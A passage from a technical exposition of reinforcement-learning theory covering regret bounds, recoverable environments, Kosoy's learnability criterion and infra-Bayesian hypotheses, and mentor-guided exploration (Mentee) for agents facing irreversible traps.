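where the superscript names the policy that acts in μ. The rewards are undiscounted, so a loss at step 5 counts as much as one at step 5,000,000. If a single press decides between reward 1 forever and reward 0 forever, an agent that presses the wrong button is asymptotically optimal from step 2 on, but its regret is m.

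Regret is also a better measure than the number of steps at which the agent's value falls more than ε below the optimal value. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove bounds on that number but concede that, in some contrived classes, the best way to keep it low is to enter a trap immediately, because the agent can never be suboptimal once inside.

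The usual goal is sublinear regret, meaning that R_m/m goes to zero. This still describes only the limit. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps may have a regret of 1,000 forever, but after a million steps that is only 0.001 per step.

The best policy π′ may be different for every m. Suppose an agent can wait without reward for as long as it likes, then collect 1 per step for as many steps as it waited, and nothing afterwards. Over 1,000 steps it should wait for 500, and over 10,000 steps for 5,000. Whenever the agent stops waiting, it is too early for large m, and if it never stops, its regret is m/2. No policy has sublinear regret in this environment, even if the agent knows the environment fully.

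### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the environment. Write π* for the policy that is optimal in μ under the agent's discounting. The environment is recoverable if

sup_π | E^{π*}[V*_μ(h_{<t})] − E^π[V*_μ(h_{<t})] | → 0.

Suppose one agent follows π* from the start, while another follows any policy for the first t − 1 steps. From step t on, both act optimally. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values vanishes as t grows. A bandit is always recoverable, because earlier pulls don't affect the arms' later rewards.

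Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, give an older condition that does not use discounting. It requires that an agent can act arbitrarily for k steps, learn what its environment is, and then catch up with an agent that was optimal from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. For any countable class of environments that meet this condition, they construct a policy that achieves the best possible long-run average reward in each one.

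They also show that a loss proportional to k would be too much. Suppose each step of working gives a reward of 1/2, and digging gives 0 until the agent has dug for more steps in a row than it has worked in total. From then on, each further step of digging gives 1, but only if the agent had worked for at least s steps. The number s is unknown, and in one environment of the class digging is never rewarded. An informed agent can always dig for long enough, so none of these environments contains a trap. But to succeed for every s, an agent must repeatedly dig for longer than it has worked in total. Where digging is never rewarded, each of these digs lowers its average reward to 1/4 or less, when it could have had 1/2 by always working.

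### From small gaps to small regret

Leike and colleagues proved that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment μ if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and the discount function meets three conditions:

- every weight γ_t is positive,
- the weights never increase, and
- H_t(ε)/t goes to zero for every ε > 0.

Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class. With a suitable discount function, it therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class.

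The proof first compares the agent's policy π with an arbitrary competitor π′ at a late step t:

E^{π′}[V^{π′}_μ] ≤ E^{π′}[V*_μ] ≤ E^π[V*_μ] + ε/2 ≤ E^π[V^π_μ] + ε.

The first inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value. The second follows from recoverability, since both expectations are close to the one under π*, and the third from optimality in mean. Let d_k be the competitor's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. By the chain of inequalities, the discounted average of d_t, d_{t+1}, … is at most ε for some t₀ and all t ≥ t₀. Recoverability covers all policies at once, so the same t₀ works for every competitor, which is essential because the best competitor changes with m.

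Regret is a plain sum, however, so the proof needs a lemma that turns small discounted averages into a small plain average. Adapting an argument from Hutter's 2006 paper on discounting, Leike and colleagues show that

d_1 + … + d_m ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)] · H_m(ε).

The idea is to add up the discounted averages that start at t₀, t₀ + 1, …, m, each with a multiplier chosen so that every d_k in this range has total weight exactly 1. For an average that starts at a step t after t₀, the multiplier is Γ_t · (1/γ_t − 1/γ_{t−1}). It exists only if the discount weights γ_t are positive, and it is non-negative only if they don't increase. The discounted averages also include steps after m, and the term with H_m(ε) bounds the resulting error.

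Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000. The horizon is 44 steps, so the regret after a million steps is at most about 10,000 + 9,900 + 45, or 2 per cent of m. As m grows, the bound on R_m/m approaches ε, which can be as small as we like. But the proof doesn't bound t₀, so it gives no rate of convergence.

### When discounting hides losses

If some weights are zero, the agent can lose reward at those steps without affecting its value. For example, suppose one arm of a bandit gives reward 1, the other gives 0, and every even step has weight zero. An agent that pulls the good arm at odd steps and the bad arm at even steps always has a gap of zero, but its regret after m steps is about m/2.

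Weights that oscillate strongly cause the same problem. If we take geometric weights and divide the weight of each even step t by t, the same agent's gap shrinks roughly like 1/t, so the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this bandit but still loses half the reward. The oscillation can also be gradual. Hutter constructs weights that rise and fall in ever longer waves, with the ratio of neighbouring weights tending to 1, and a reward sequence whose discounted value under these weights converges to a number below its average reward.

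The third condition rules out horizons that grow too fast. Leike and colleagues warn that the theorem can fail if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, because the agent might repeatedly explore for a fixed fraction of its horizon, each time losing an amount comparable to all its earlier losses. This does happen on individual runs. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the Thompson-sampling agent that follows a bad draw from step 8,000 to step 160,000 loses about 76,000 in that block alone, and such blocks recur forever.

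Regret is an expectation, though, and the probability of a bad draw goes to zero. The lemma is useless for these weights, since H_m(0.01) is 99m, but the proof can be repaired. If the competitor switches to the optimal policy after step m, its reward up to then doesn't change. By recoverability, its expected value is then at least about as high as the agent's, so the steps after m can no longer offset a loss before m. With this change, the theorem also covers horizons proportional to age. This agrees with Hutter's result that, for fixed reward sequences, the average reward converges if the discounted value converges and Γ_t/γ_t grows at most in proportion to t.

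The theorem fails under faster growth. Take the weights 1/(t · ln² t), starting at step 2, and let the agent pull the bad arm from step k to step 2k for k = 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ and so on, each the square of the one before. The run that starts at step 10⁸ covers less than 4 per cent of the remaining weight, and later runs cover ever smaller shares, so the gap goes to zero. But at the end of every run, the agent has lost at least half the reward it could have collected by then.

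### Two demands on the horizon

The theorem limits how fast the horizon may grow, but recoverability is hard to satisfy unless the horizon grows. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step at home and needs one unrewarded step to return if it has wandered off. With γ = 0.9, its optimal value is 1 at home and 0.9 away from home. A robot that is away at step t is 0.1 worse off, however large t is, so the environment isn't recoverable. Under geometric discounting, recovery would have to get faster and faster over time to meet the condition.

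This excludes most ordinary decision processes. Leike calls a process weakly communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. The robot's environment is weakly communicating. If the horizon grows without bound, every finite-state weakly communicating process is recoverable, because any detour eventually uses a negligible share of the remaining weight.

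The weights e^(−√t)/√t meet both conditions. A ten-step detour uses up about 39 per cent of the remaining weight at step 100, 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000. The horizon still grows only like √t, and for ε = 0.01 it is about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000, less than 1 per cent of the agent's age.

Without recoverability, even the policy that is optimal under the agent's discounting can have linear regret. Suppose one place gives a reward of 1/2 per step and another gives 1, and walking between them takes ten unrewarded steps each way. The agent starts at the first place and knows all this. With γ = 0.9, moving has a normalized value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while staying has a value of 1/2, so the optimal policy is to stay. Over 10,000 steps the agent collects 5,000, while an agent that moved at once would have collected 9,990. Recoverability fails here because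 its definition uses an absolute value, so it also rules out cases where a policy that departs from the discounted optimum ends up better off. With the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, the optimal policy starts walking at step 61, and its regret never exceeds 30.

In their 2017 summary, Leike and colleagues call recoverability necessary for this reason. It is necessary for a general theorem, but not in every environment. The example of the robot that can wander off violates it under geometric discounting, yet an agent that is optimal in mean there still has sublinear regret, because it spends a vanishing share of its time away from home.

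### Low regret without a vanishing gap

The converse of the theorem is false. The agent that pulls the bad arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only logarithmic regret, but under geometric discounting it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

This agent is weakly optimal, which under geometric discounting is enough for sublinear regret in a recoverable environment. With this discounting, every multiplier in the lemma except the first equals 1, so the plain sum of the gaps controls the regret. If the average gap goes to zero, so does the regret per step, even if the gap itself doesn't.

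### Why no single rate covers every environment

Much more precise results are known for small classes. Leike reports that in bandits with K arms, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(Km). For ten arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of m, up to a constant factor. In Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, the lower bound is of order √(DSAm), where the diameter D measures how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. A known algorithm achieves DS√(Am), up to logarithmic factors. The agent may also have to find out which of countably many ways of summarising its history yields a Markov decision process. Regret of order m^(2/3) is then possible, up to logarithmic factors, if the resulting process is weakly communicating.

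No such bound can hold for all computable environments, even if we remove every trap. One counterexample is a lock with an n-bit code. The agent enters one bit per step, in separate blocks of n bits. If a block matches the code, the lock opens and every later step gives a reward of 1. A wrong block only delays the agent, and it gives no hint about which bits were right.

If the code is random and the agent never repeats an attempt, it is equally likely to succeed on its first, second, …, or last possible attempt. The average is

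(2^n + 1)/2

attempts, which is 512.5 for n = 10. These take 5,125 steps, whereas an agent that knew the code would need 10, so the average regret is eventually 5,115. No policy has a lower average over all the codes. A prior that favours simple codes finds those sooner, but only by trying others later. For every policy, there is therefore some 10-bit code with an expected regret of at least 5,115.

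The universal class contains locks of every length. In a million steps, an agent can try 33,333 of the roughly one billion 30-bit codes, or 0.003 per cent. For at least one 30-bit code, the agent's expected regret after a million steps is above 999,900. We can choose a longer code for any larger m, so the worst regret over the class stays close to m. In each lock, however, R_m/m goes to zero for a policy that tries every code.

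The difficulty here comes from the number of candidate environments, since an n-bit code gives 2^n of them. The error bound for BayesExp with finitely many candidates also grew in proportion to their number. Lattimore and colleagues prove a similar bound for infinite classes that finitely many environments approximate to within ε, but the class of all computable environments has no uniform finite bound. Structure can help a great deal. If the lock clicked after every correct bit, the first attempt would reveal the whole code and the second would open it.

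The locks rule out only a bound with the same constants for every environment. In any one lock, an agent that tries each code once has a regret of at most n · 2^n, however large m becomes. The locks therefore leave open a bound such as C · √m, where the constant C depends on the environment.

A milder version of Ryabko and Hutter's digging example rules this out too. Suppose digging starts to yield reward once the agent has dug for more than n^(3/4) steps in a row, where n is the number of steps it has worked. After a million steps of work, this takes about 31,600 steps, a small enough share for the agent to recover. To have sublinear regret for every s, the agent must make infinitely many such digs. It can start them at random and ever more rarely, but where digging never yields reward, its regret still reaches the order of m^(3/4) infinitely often, up to logarithmic factors. This eventually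 exceeds C · √m for any C. With an exponent closer to 1 in place of 3/4, the same argument excludes every bound of the form C · m^a with a below 1.

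## Learnability as vanishing regret for ever more patient agents

No single rate bounds regret in every computable environment, even if we exclude environments with traps. A weaker requirement is that, in each environment, the share of reward an agent loses approaches zero, however slowly, as the agent becomes more patient. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion, made this requirement central to the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. Its goal is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

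### Changing the discount rate instead of the time

Asymptotic optimality fixes the discount function and lets time run on. Kosoy fixes the starting point, measures value from the first step, and lets the discount rate γ approach 1. Under geometric discounting, the value of a policy π in an environment μ before anything has happened is

V^π_{μ,γ} = (1 − γ) · E[r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …],

and the normalised regret of π is its shortfall from the best possible value,

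Reg_γ(π, μ) = V*_{μ,γ} − V^π_{μ,γ}.

This is the gap Δ_1 from the earlier definitions. Because it starts at step 1, it includes every loss in the agent's life.

A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ below 1, such that for every μ in the class

Reg_γ(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Kosoy calls such a family a metapolicy.

An agent that wastes its first thousand steps loses up to 63 per cent of the value at γ = 0.999, but only up to 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999999. An agent can therefore waste any fixed number of steps and still satisfy learnability, as it can with asymptotic optimality. An agent that ruins itself at step 1 doesn't satisfy learnability, because it loses the same share of the value at every γ.

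Discounting gives late failures little weight. In Orseau's counterexample, AIXI stops exploring and then loses 1/2 at every step. If γ = 0.99 and this failure begins at step 1,000, it lowers the value at step 1 by only about 0.00002.

A family of agents can also learn a class even if none of its members is asymptotically optimal. Suppose two arms of a bandit give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It pulls each arm about 1/√(1 − γ) times, then always pulls the one that gave the reward more often. For γ = 0.9999, it first pulls each arm 100 times. This exploration lowers normalised value by 0.002, and the agent settles on the worse arm about once in 500 runs, which loses another 0.0004 on average. Both losses vanish as γ approaches 1. But each agent has some chance of staying with the worse arm forever, so it fails all three definitions of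 asymptotic optimality.

Kosoy has pointed out that the same freedom matters when a policy might enter a trap. If a fixed policy enters a trap with probability p, its regret stays near p or above even as γ approaches 1. A family of policies, one for each γ, can lower p as γ rises.

Sublinear regret, the goal of the previous section, is enough for learnability. Suppose a policy has undiscounted regret R_m over the first m steps. Summation by parts gives

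Reg_γ(π, μ) ≤ (1 − γ)² · (R_1 + γ R_2 + γ² R_3 + …).

The right side is a weighted average of the ratios R_m/m, and the weight moves to larger m as γ approaches 1. So if R_m/m goes to zero as m grows, the normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. For R_m = √m, the bound is about 0.89 · √(1 − γ), or 0.009 at γ = 0.9999.

### Kosoy's reasons for the criterion

The definition predates the 2018 agenda, as Kosoy was already working with learnable classes and metapolicies in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2017. In a discussion of the agenda, she defended asking for some form of asymptotic optimality, but stressed that she takes the limit in the discount parameter rather than in time, because a limit in time gives up most of the utility. She credited this point to the researcher she was debating, who had raised it in an earlier exchange.

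That researcher wanted to go further and drop guarantees for each environment, arguing that a designer should build something like AIXI with a suitable fixed prior, much as evolution did for animals by trying many priors. Kosoy replied that an agent's success in our world shouldn't be a coincidence, and that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds. An agent that thinks raising its left arm may send it to hell will never raise the arm to find out. She calls this failure "Bayesian paranoia", and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors produce it too. The other researcher still held that evolution explains why an animal has a good prior, but agreed that we still need to explain why any simple prior works well in our universe for agents with limited computing power.

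The agenda starts from AIXI, and her 2018 list of AIXI's flaws begins with traps. She mentioned Leike's regret bounds for general environments but noted that they exclude geometric discounting. She saw a related idea in Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents, but their formalism didn't convince her. In 2023 she objected that the reflective oracles of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein require all the agents to share the same oracle. These remarks show that she measured her aims against the literature on universal agents, but not that any one of its theorems led her to the discount limit.

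### Each environment separately or all at once

Under this definition, the patience an agent needs can depend on the environment. Uniform learnability is stronger and requires the largest regret over the whole class to go to zero.

The class of all combination locks from the previous section is learnable, but not uniformly. An agent that tries all codes of length 1, then all codes of length 2, and so on, opens any 10-bit lock within about 18,500 steps, so its regret there is below 0.02 at γ = 0.999999. For a 30-bit lock the same search can take 62 billion steps, in which case the regret at this γ is close to 1. A more patient agent would have low regret on the 30-bit lock but not on a much longer one.

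In a finite class the two requirements are equivalent, because the largest of finitely many regrets goes to zero if each of them does. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. To see why, list the environments as μ_1, μ_2, … and choose for each n a family that learns the first n. For some threshold g_n below 1, this family's regret is at most 1/n in all n environments whenever γ is at least g_n. We can choose the thresholds so that they increase towards 1, and use the nth family when γ is at least g_n but below g_{n+1}. Once γ reaches g_k, the regret in μ_k is at most 1/n, where n is the index of the family in use. Since n grows without bound as γ approaches 1, the regret goes to zero.

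### Bayes-optimal agents learn whatever is learnable

If a countable class of environments is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior w that gives every environment in the class a positive weight will learn it. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, a companion to a 2025 introduction to Kosoy's theory, proves this by contradiction, but there is also a direct argument.

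The Bayes regret of a policy is its average regret under the prior:

BR_γ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · Reg_γ(π, ν).

Let B_γ be the Bayes-optimal policy at discount rate γ. It has the highest average value of all policies, and the average of the optimal values doesn't depend on the policy, so B_γ has the lowest Bayes regret. If some family π_γ learns the class, then

w(μ) · Reg_γ(B_γ, μ) ≤ BR_γ(B_γ) ≤ BR_γ(π_γ) → 0.

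The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of a sum in which no term is negative. For the limit, given any ε > 0, some finite set of environments carries all but ε/2 of the prior weight. The other environments add at most ε/2 to the Bayes regret of π_γ, since no regret exceeds 1. The finite set adds less than ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1. Dividing by w(μ) shows that the regret of B_γ in μ goes to zero.

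Hutter's proof about self-optimising policies has the same form, but it uses posterior weights, and its comparison policy has to do well on the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces. The comparison policy doesn't have to do that here, because both policies start from the empty history. This proof still needs a countable class of environments. In an uncountable class, most environments must have weight zero, and a Bayes-optimal agent can neglect any one of them without lowering its average performance.

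In the two-button example, with a weight of 0.05 on the generous environment and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never tests the unknown button. Its regret in the generous environment is 0.5 and its Bayes regret is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the bound, 0.025/0.05 = 0.5, equals its regret there. Testing becomes worthwhile when the weight reaches (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold falls from 0.091 at γ = 0.9 to 0.0099 at γ = 0.99, so the agent starts testing once γ reaches about 0.947. At γ = 0.99 it has no regret in the generous environment and a regret of 0.005 in the other. Because the threshold approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, a patient enough agent tests the button for any positive weight.

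Dogmatic priors do no lasting harm inside a learnable class for the same reason. Suppose the left button pays 0.02. The agent gives weight 0.01 to an environment where the right button always pays 1, and weight 0.99 to one where pressing it brings a hundred steps without reward, after which the agent can go back to the left button. Trying the right button once is worth

0.01 + 0.99 × γ¹⁰⁰ × 0.02,

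compared with 0.02 for staying with the left. At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 0.017 and the agent stays. At γ = 0.999 it comes to 0.028 and the agent takes the risk. The switch happens near γ = 0.993. If the punishment lasted forever, trying the right button would be worth 0.01 at every γ, and no amount of patience would help. But the class would then contain a trap. An agent that tried the right button would lose everything in the punishing environment, and one that didn't would lose nearly everything in the other.

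The result requires the designer to fix the prior before γ approaches 1, because at any fixed γ some prior still deters the agent. The proof also gives little indication of how patient the agent must be. If the true environment has weight 2^(−20), for example, the bound guarantees a regret below 0.01 only once the Bayes regret is below about one in a hundred million.

For the same reason, the environments must not depend on γ. A punishment that lasted 1/(1 − γ) steps would take up about 63 per cent of the discount weight no matter how patient the agent was. Orseau's environment has punishments of this kind, with lengths calculated from the agent's discount function.

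### How large a learnable class can be

The universal class isn't learnable because it contains both versions of the world in which one press fixes the reward at 1 or 0 forever. At every γ, any policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them. Kosoy concludes that no agent can be asymptotically optimal in all environments, where the limit is in the discount rate. Inq is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment in the other sense, where the limit is in time.

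Learnability is a property of a class of environments, not of a single environment. A class with one member is always learnable, because the optimal policies for that member have zero regret. Kosoy considers a variant in which a fair coin inside the environment decides which button is good. The agent is ruined half the time, but its regret is zero, because an agent that knew the environment would do no better. Whether the world contains a trap in this sense depends on which uncertainty the designer models as the agent's ignorance and which as randomness in the world.

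A learnable class can still be very large. Leike and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling with a suitable discount function, such as e^(−√t)/√t, has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of a countable class. Sublinear regret implies learnability, so the computable environments that are recoverable under this discount function form a learnable class. By the theorem above, Bayes-optimal agents with ordinary geometric discounting learn it too, as long as their prior covers exactly this class. Geometric discounting no longer conflicts with recoverability here, because each agent in the family keeps a fixed horizon and the horizon lengthens only from one agent to the next.

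This doesn't give a designer a usable prior, because no program can decide in general whether a computable environment is recoverable. The program would have to determine whether a simulation ever permanently closes off a source of reward. The designer has to choose a narrower class and argue that the world belongs to it.

### Rates, computation and richer hypotheses

Learnability is a minimum requirement in the agenda, whose goals also include regret bounds with explicit rates. Any finite delay becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. In the earlier pit example, an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping at each step, and after escaping it receives a reward of 1 at every step. Being in the pit has a value of about 0.001 at γ = 0.999 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99999999. Kosoy accepts that at a fixed γ the notion of a trap is fuzzy and covers any action that loses a substantial fraction of the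 value. She compares the discount limit to the study of algorithms, which usually starts with how running time grows and only later turns to particular inputs.

Kosoy's 2023 restatement considers a hoped-for regret bound of order K^a · D^b · T^c with c below 1, where K is the length of the environment's description, D is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and T is the time horizon. An n-bit lock is a counterexample. Its K and D are about n, but opening it without the code takes on the order of 2^n steps. If T is also about 2^n, the regret is of order T, which for large n exceeds the proposed bound of a power of n times T^c. Kosoy also finds most known bounds unsatisfactory because they describe agents that learn only through many rounds of trial and error. She wants bounds for agents that extrapolate, perhaps by exploiting the way real processes separate into fast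 and slow or large and small.

The computation must also be feasible. Kosoy calls an algorithm weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and strongly feasible if it is polynomial in the length of their descriptions. With 30-bit descriptions, there can be about a billion hypotheses, so the running time can be polynomial in a billion under the weak definition but only in 30 under the strong one. Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is often not even weakly feasible. It is intractable even when the hypotheses are a handful of small Markov decision processes, although Thompson sampling can approach the Bayes-optimal policy's performance in the limit if there are no traps.

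If regret only had to vanish, at no particular rate, requiring fast computation would rule out almost nothing. A learner could use a very slow algorithm and postpone each long calculation until enough time had passed for it to count as polynomial. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, therefore require regret of at most a polynomial times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0.

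The hardest requirement to meet is that the class of hypotheses contain the true environment. The agent can only compute with hypotheses simpler than itself, but the world is more complex than the agent and may contain other agents like it. The true environment is then outside the class, and a guarantee proved for the class may not hold there.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.2 each time it presses the good button, nothing for the bad one, and a further 0.8 whenever a lamp lights up. The class assumes that the lamp lights up independently at each step with some fixed probability. Consider a policy that presses the bad button as long as the lamp has strictly alternated between off and on, and the good button from then on. In every environment in the class, the alternation breaks within three steps on average, so the policy learns the class uniformly. If the lamp really does alternate forever,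 the agent always presses the bad button and gets an average of 0.4 per step instead of 0.6.

A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid this mistake, since pressing the bad button never helps it, but it can make others. Its prior might lead it to expect that messages promising a later reward for pressing the bad button appear only where the promises are true. An environment outside the class could then keep the agent pressing the button for a large part of its life by sending one false promise after another.

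### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's answer is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In 2018 she called such hypotheses incomplete models, and the theory she has since developed with Alexander Appel is known as infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis Φ is a set of environments, closed under limits and under mixing. The agent assigns no probabilities within the set and judges a policy by the value it guarantees there:

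V^π_{Φ,γ} = min_{μ∈Φ} V^π_{μ,γ}.

Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Every second bit is 1, and the bits in between come from a source too complex for the agent to model. The set of all environments in which every second bit is 1 is a simple, true hypothesis. An agent that knows only this can predict 1 at every second step and toss a coin at the others, which guarantees an average reward of 3/4.

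Regret compares the agent with the best guarantee that an agent who knew Φ could have:

Reg_γ(π, Φ) = max_{π′} V^{π′}_{Φ,γ} − V^π_{Φ,γ}.

A class of such hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes this regret go to zero for each Φ as γ approaches 1. An ordinary environment is a set with one member, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case, and classes with traps remain unlearnable. The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies also still holds. Its proof uses only two facts: regrets lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal policy minimises their average under the prior. Both remain true if we replace each value with a guaranteed value.

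The extension helps with the lamp only if the class of hypotheses is rich enough. If each hypothesis just limits the lamp's probability of being on to some interval at every step, the flawed policy still learns the class. To keep the agent on the bad button, an adversary choosing from the set would have to light the lamp every second step, giving the agent 0.8 each time to make it lose 0.2 per step. Keeping the lamp off would leave the agent with less reward, so the alternation is never the worst case and the flaw doesn't show up in the regret. Now add the hypothesis "the lamp is on at every even step", which guarantees 0.6 to an agent that always presses the good button. An adversary bound by this hypothesis can still leave the lamp off at odd steps, and this alternation holds the flawed policy to 0.4. The policy's regret is then about 0.2 at every γ close to 1, so it no longer learns the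 class. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs hypotheses that cover most of the good things that happen to it as well as the dangers.

### Regret bounds against the worst case

The first explicit regret rates were for bandits. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied hypotheses that restrict each arm's outcome by linear equations and leave the rest to an adversary. Regret over T rounds is of order √T, as in ordinary linear bandits. The factor multiplying √T depends on the dimension of the hypothesis space, the number of equations, and how sharply the set of permitted outcomes meets the boundary of the set of possible outcomes.

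Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduced the dependence on Z from Z² to Z and asked which classes allow regret of order T^p with p below 1. They call these classes learnable, a stricter use of the word because one rate has to cover the whole class. Whether a class is learnable in this sense depends on how much regret an agent must risk against hypotheses that it can't yet tell apart from its current forecast. The class is learnable if this regret shrinks like some power of the permitted forecasting error and the agent can keep its total forecasting error sublinear, but not if the regret shrinks more slowly than every power.

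The forecasting method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the current forecast, and the method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The forecast can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth.

Appel and Kosoy also study decision processes with S states and A actions, in which an adversary picks each transition from an unknown set and the agent starts over every H steps. They obtain regret of order H · √(S³AT) over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With rewards on the same scale and constants ignored, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds about S⁷A, or 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

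Regret here is measured against a guarantee, which matters because some of these processes force regret exponential in H when the agent is compared with the best policy in hindsight. A guarantee is easier to match, but it still constrains the agent in a favorable environment. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must earn nearly as much as the best of their guarantees.

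These algorithms may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which arms and outcomes are points in a ball. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome it considers possible so far. It plays the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. The number of enlargements is at most logarithmic, because each one at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret over T rounds with blocks of fixed length is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. If the learner instead ends a block as soon as the outcomes look inconsistent with the ellipsoid, the regret drops to √T, or 1,000. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement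 from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex or the ball of arms with a general polytope, make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. In most of these cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning the hypothesis is hard.

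Partial hypotheses also change pure prediction. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets a learner predict several possible labels. The prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual label and contains none that the true hypothesis rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, depending on the hypothesis class.

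*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an implemented agent. In one test, two arms give rewards with probabilities that can change at every step within known limits. The infra-Bayesian agent has lower worst-case regret than a classical Bayesian agent but, as the paper notes, does no real learning. Even if one arm keeps giving more reward, the agent doesn't switch to it, because its hypothesis doesn't imply that the pattern will continue.

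All these bounds concern agents that repeatedly face a new round or episode. For a single unbroken life, Kosoy has proved that hypotheses with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does.

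## What can be guaranteed when traps exist

An agent that doesn't know where the traps are may have no safe way to find out, and the example with two irreversible buttons shows that patience doesn't help. Any guarantee then requires extra help or assumptions, or a lower standard. The agent can learn from someone who already avoids the traps, its designers can assume that there will be enough warning, or they can require only that the agent act well by its own beliefs.

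### Letting a mentor explore

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also construct Mentee, an agent that leaves deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, either the mentor chooses the action or Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal one. The mentor can be a person or a program and doesn't have to be good at collecting reward, but the designers must trust it not to cause the disasters they fear from reckless exploration. For example, they would want a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

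Mentee has one prior over the universal class of environments and another over a countable class of policies that includes the mentor's. Both have finite entropy. For every length m, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn, about the environment and about the mentor, from m steps of mentorship. It then defers with probability

Σ_m Σ_k 1/(m²(m+1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · V_IG(m, k) },

where k runs from 0 to m − 1, V_IG(m, k) is the information gain expected from an m-step period that began k steps ago, and η is a positive constant. The rule closely resembles Inq's. But Inq goes on whatever expedition would teach it most, while Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's likely behaviour.

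If the horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring goes to zero with probability 1, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's value also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's:

lim inf [V^M_μ(h_{<t}) − V^h_μ(h_{<t})] ≥ 0 with probability 1,

where M is Mentee's policy and h the mentor's. Once the mentor has little left to teach, Mentee estimates both values accurately. Suppose each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, and Mentee now almost always acts for itself. Its policy looks at least as good as the mentor's in the mixture ξ, so in μ it can be worse by at most about 0.02.

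A good mentor can therefore correct a dogmatic prior. If Mentee believes that pressing the right button leads to hell, seeing the mentor press it and receive a reward of 1 refutes that belief. But if the mentor always presses the left button, Mentee may do the same forever and still satisfy the theorem.

A more serious weakness is that the theorem, like asymptotic optimality, compares the two values from the history Mentee has produced. In the button example, the safe button pays 1/2, while the red button fixes the reward at 1 forever in the kind world and at 0 forever in the cruel one. If the mentor never presses red but Mentee gives the kind world a weight of 0.6, the Bayes-optimal action is to press red. In the cruel world Mentee then gets 0 forever, but the mentor could do no better from there, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration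 is safe, and that poor generalisation could lead it to destruction when it acts for itself.

They also consider letting the mentor veto dangerous actions, and think this is the better solution if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began to carry it out.

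### Mentee among the traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in the 10×10 grids where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. Dispensers were as common as traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave a penalty of 30 per step forever. Every dispenser was at least five moves from the start. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. All the agents planned as in the earlier tests of Inq, but simulated twice as many futures per decision.

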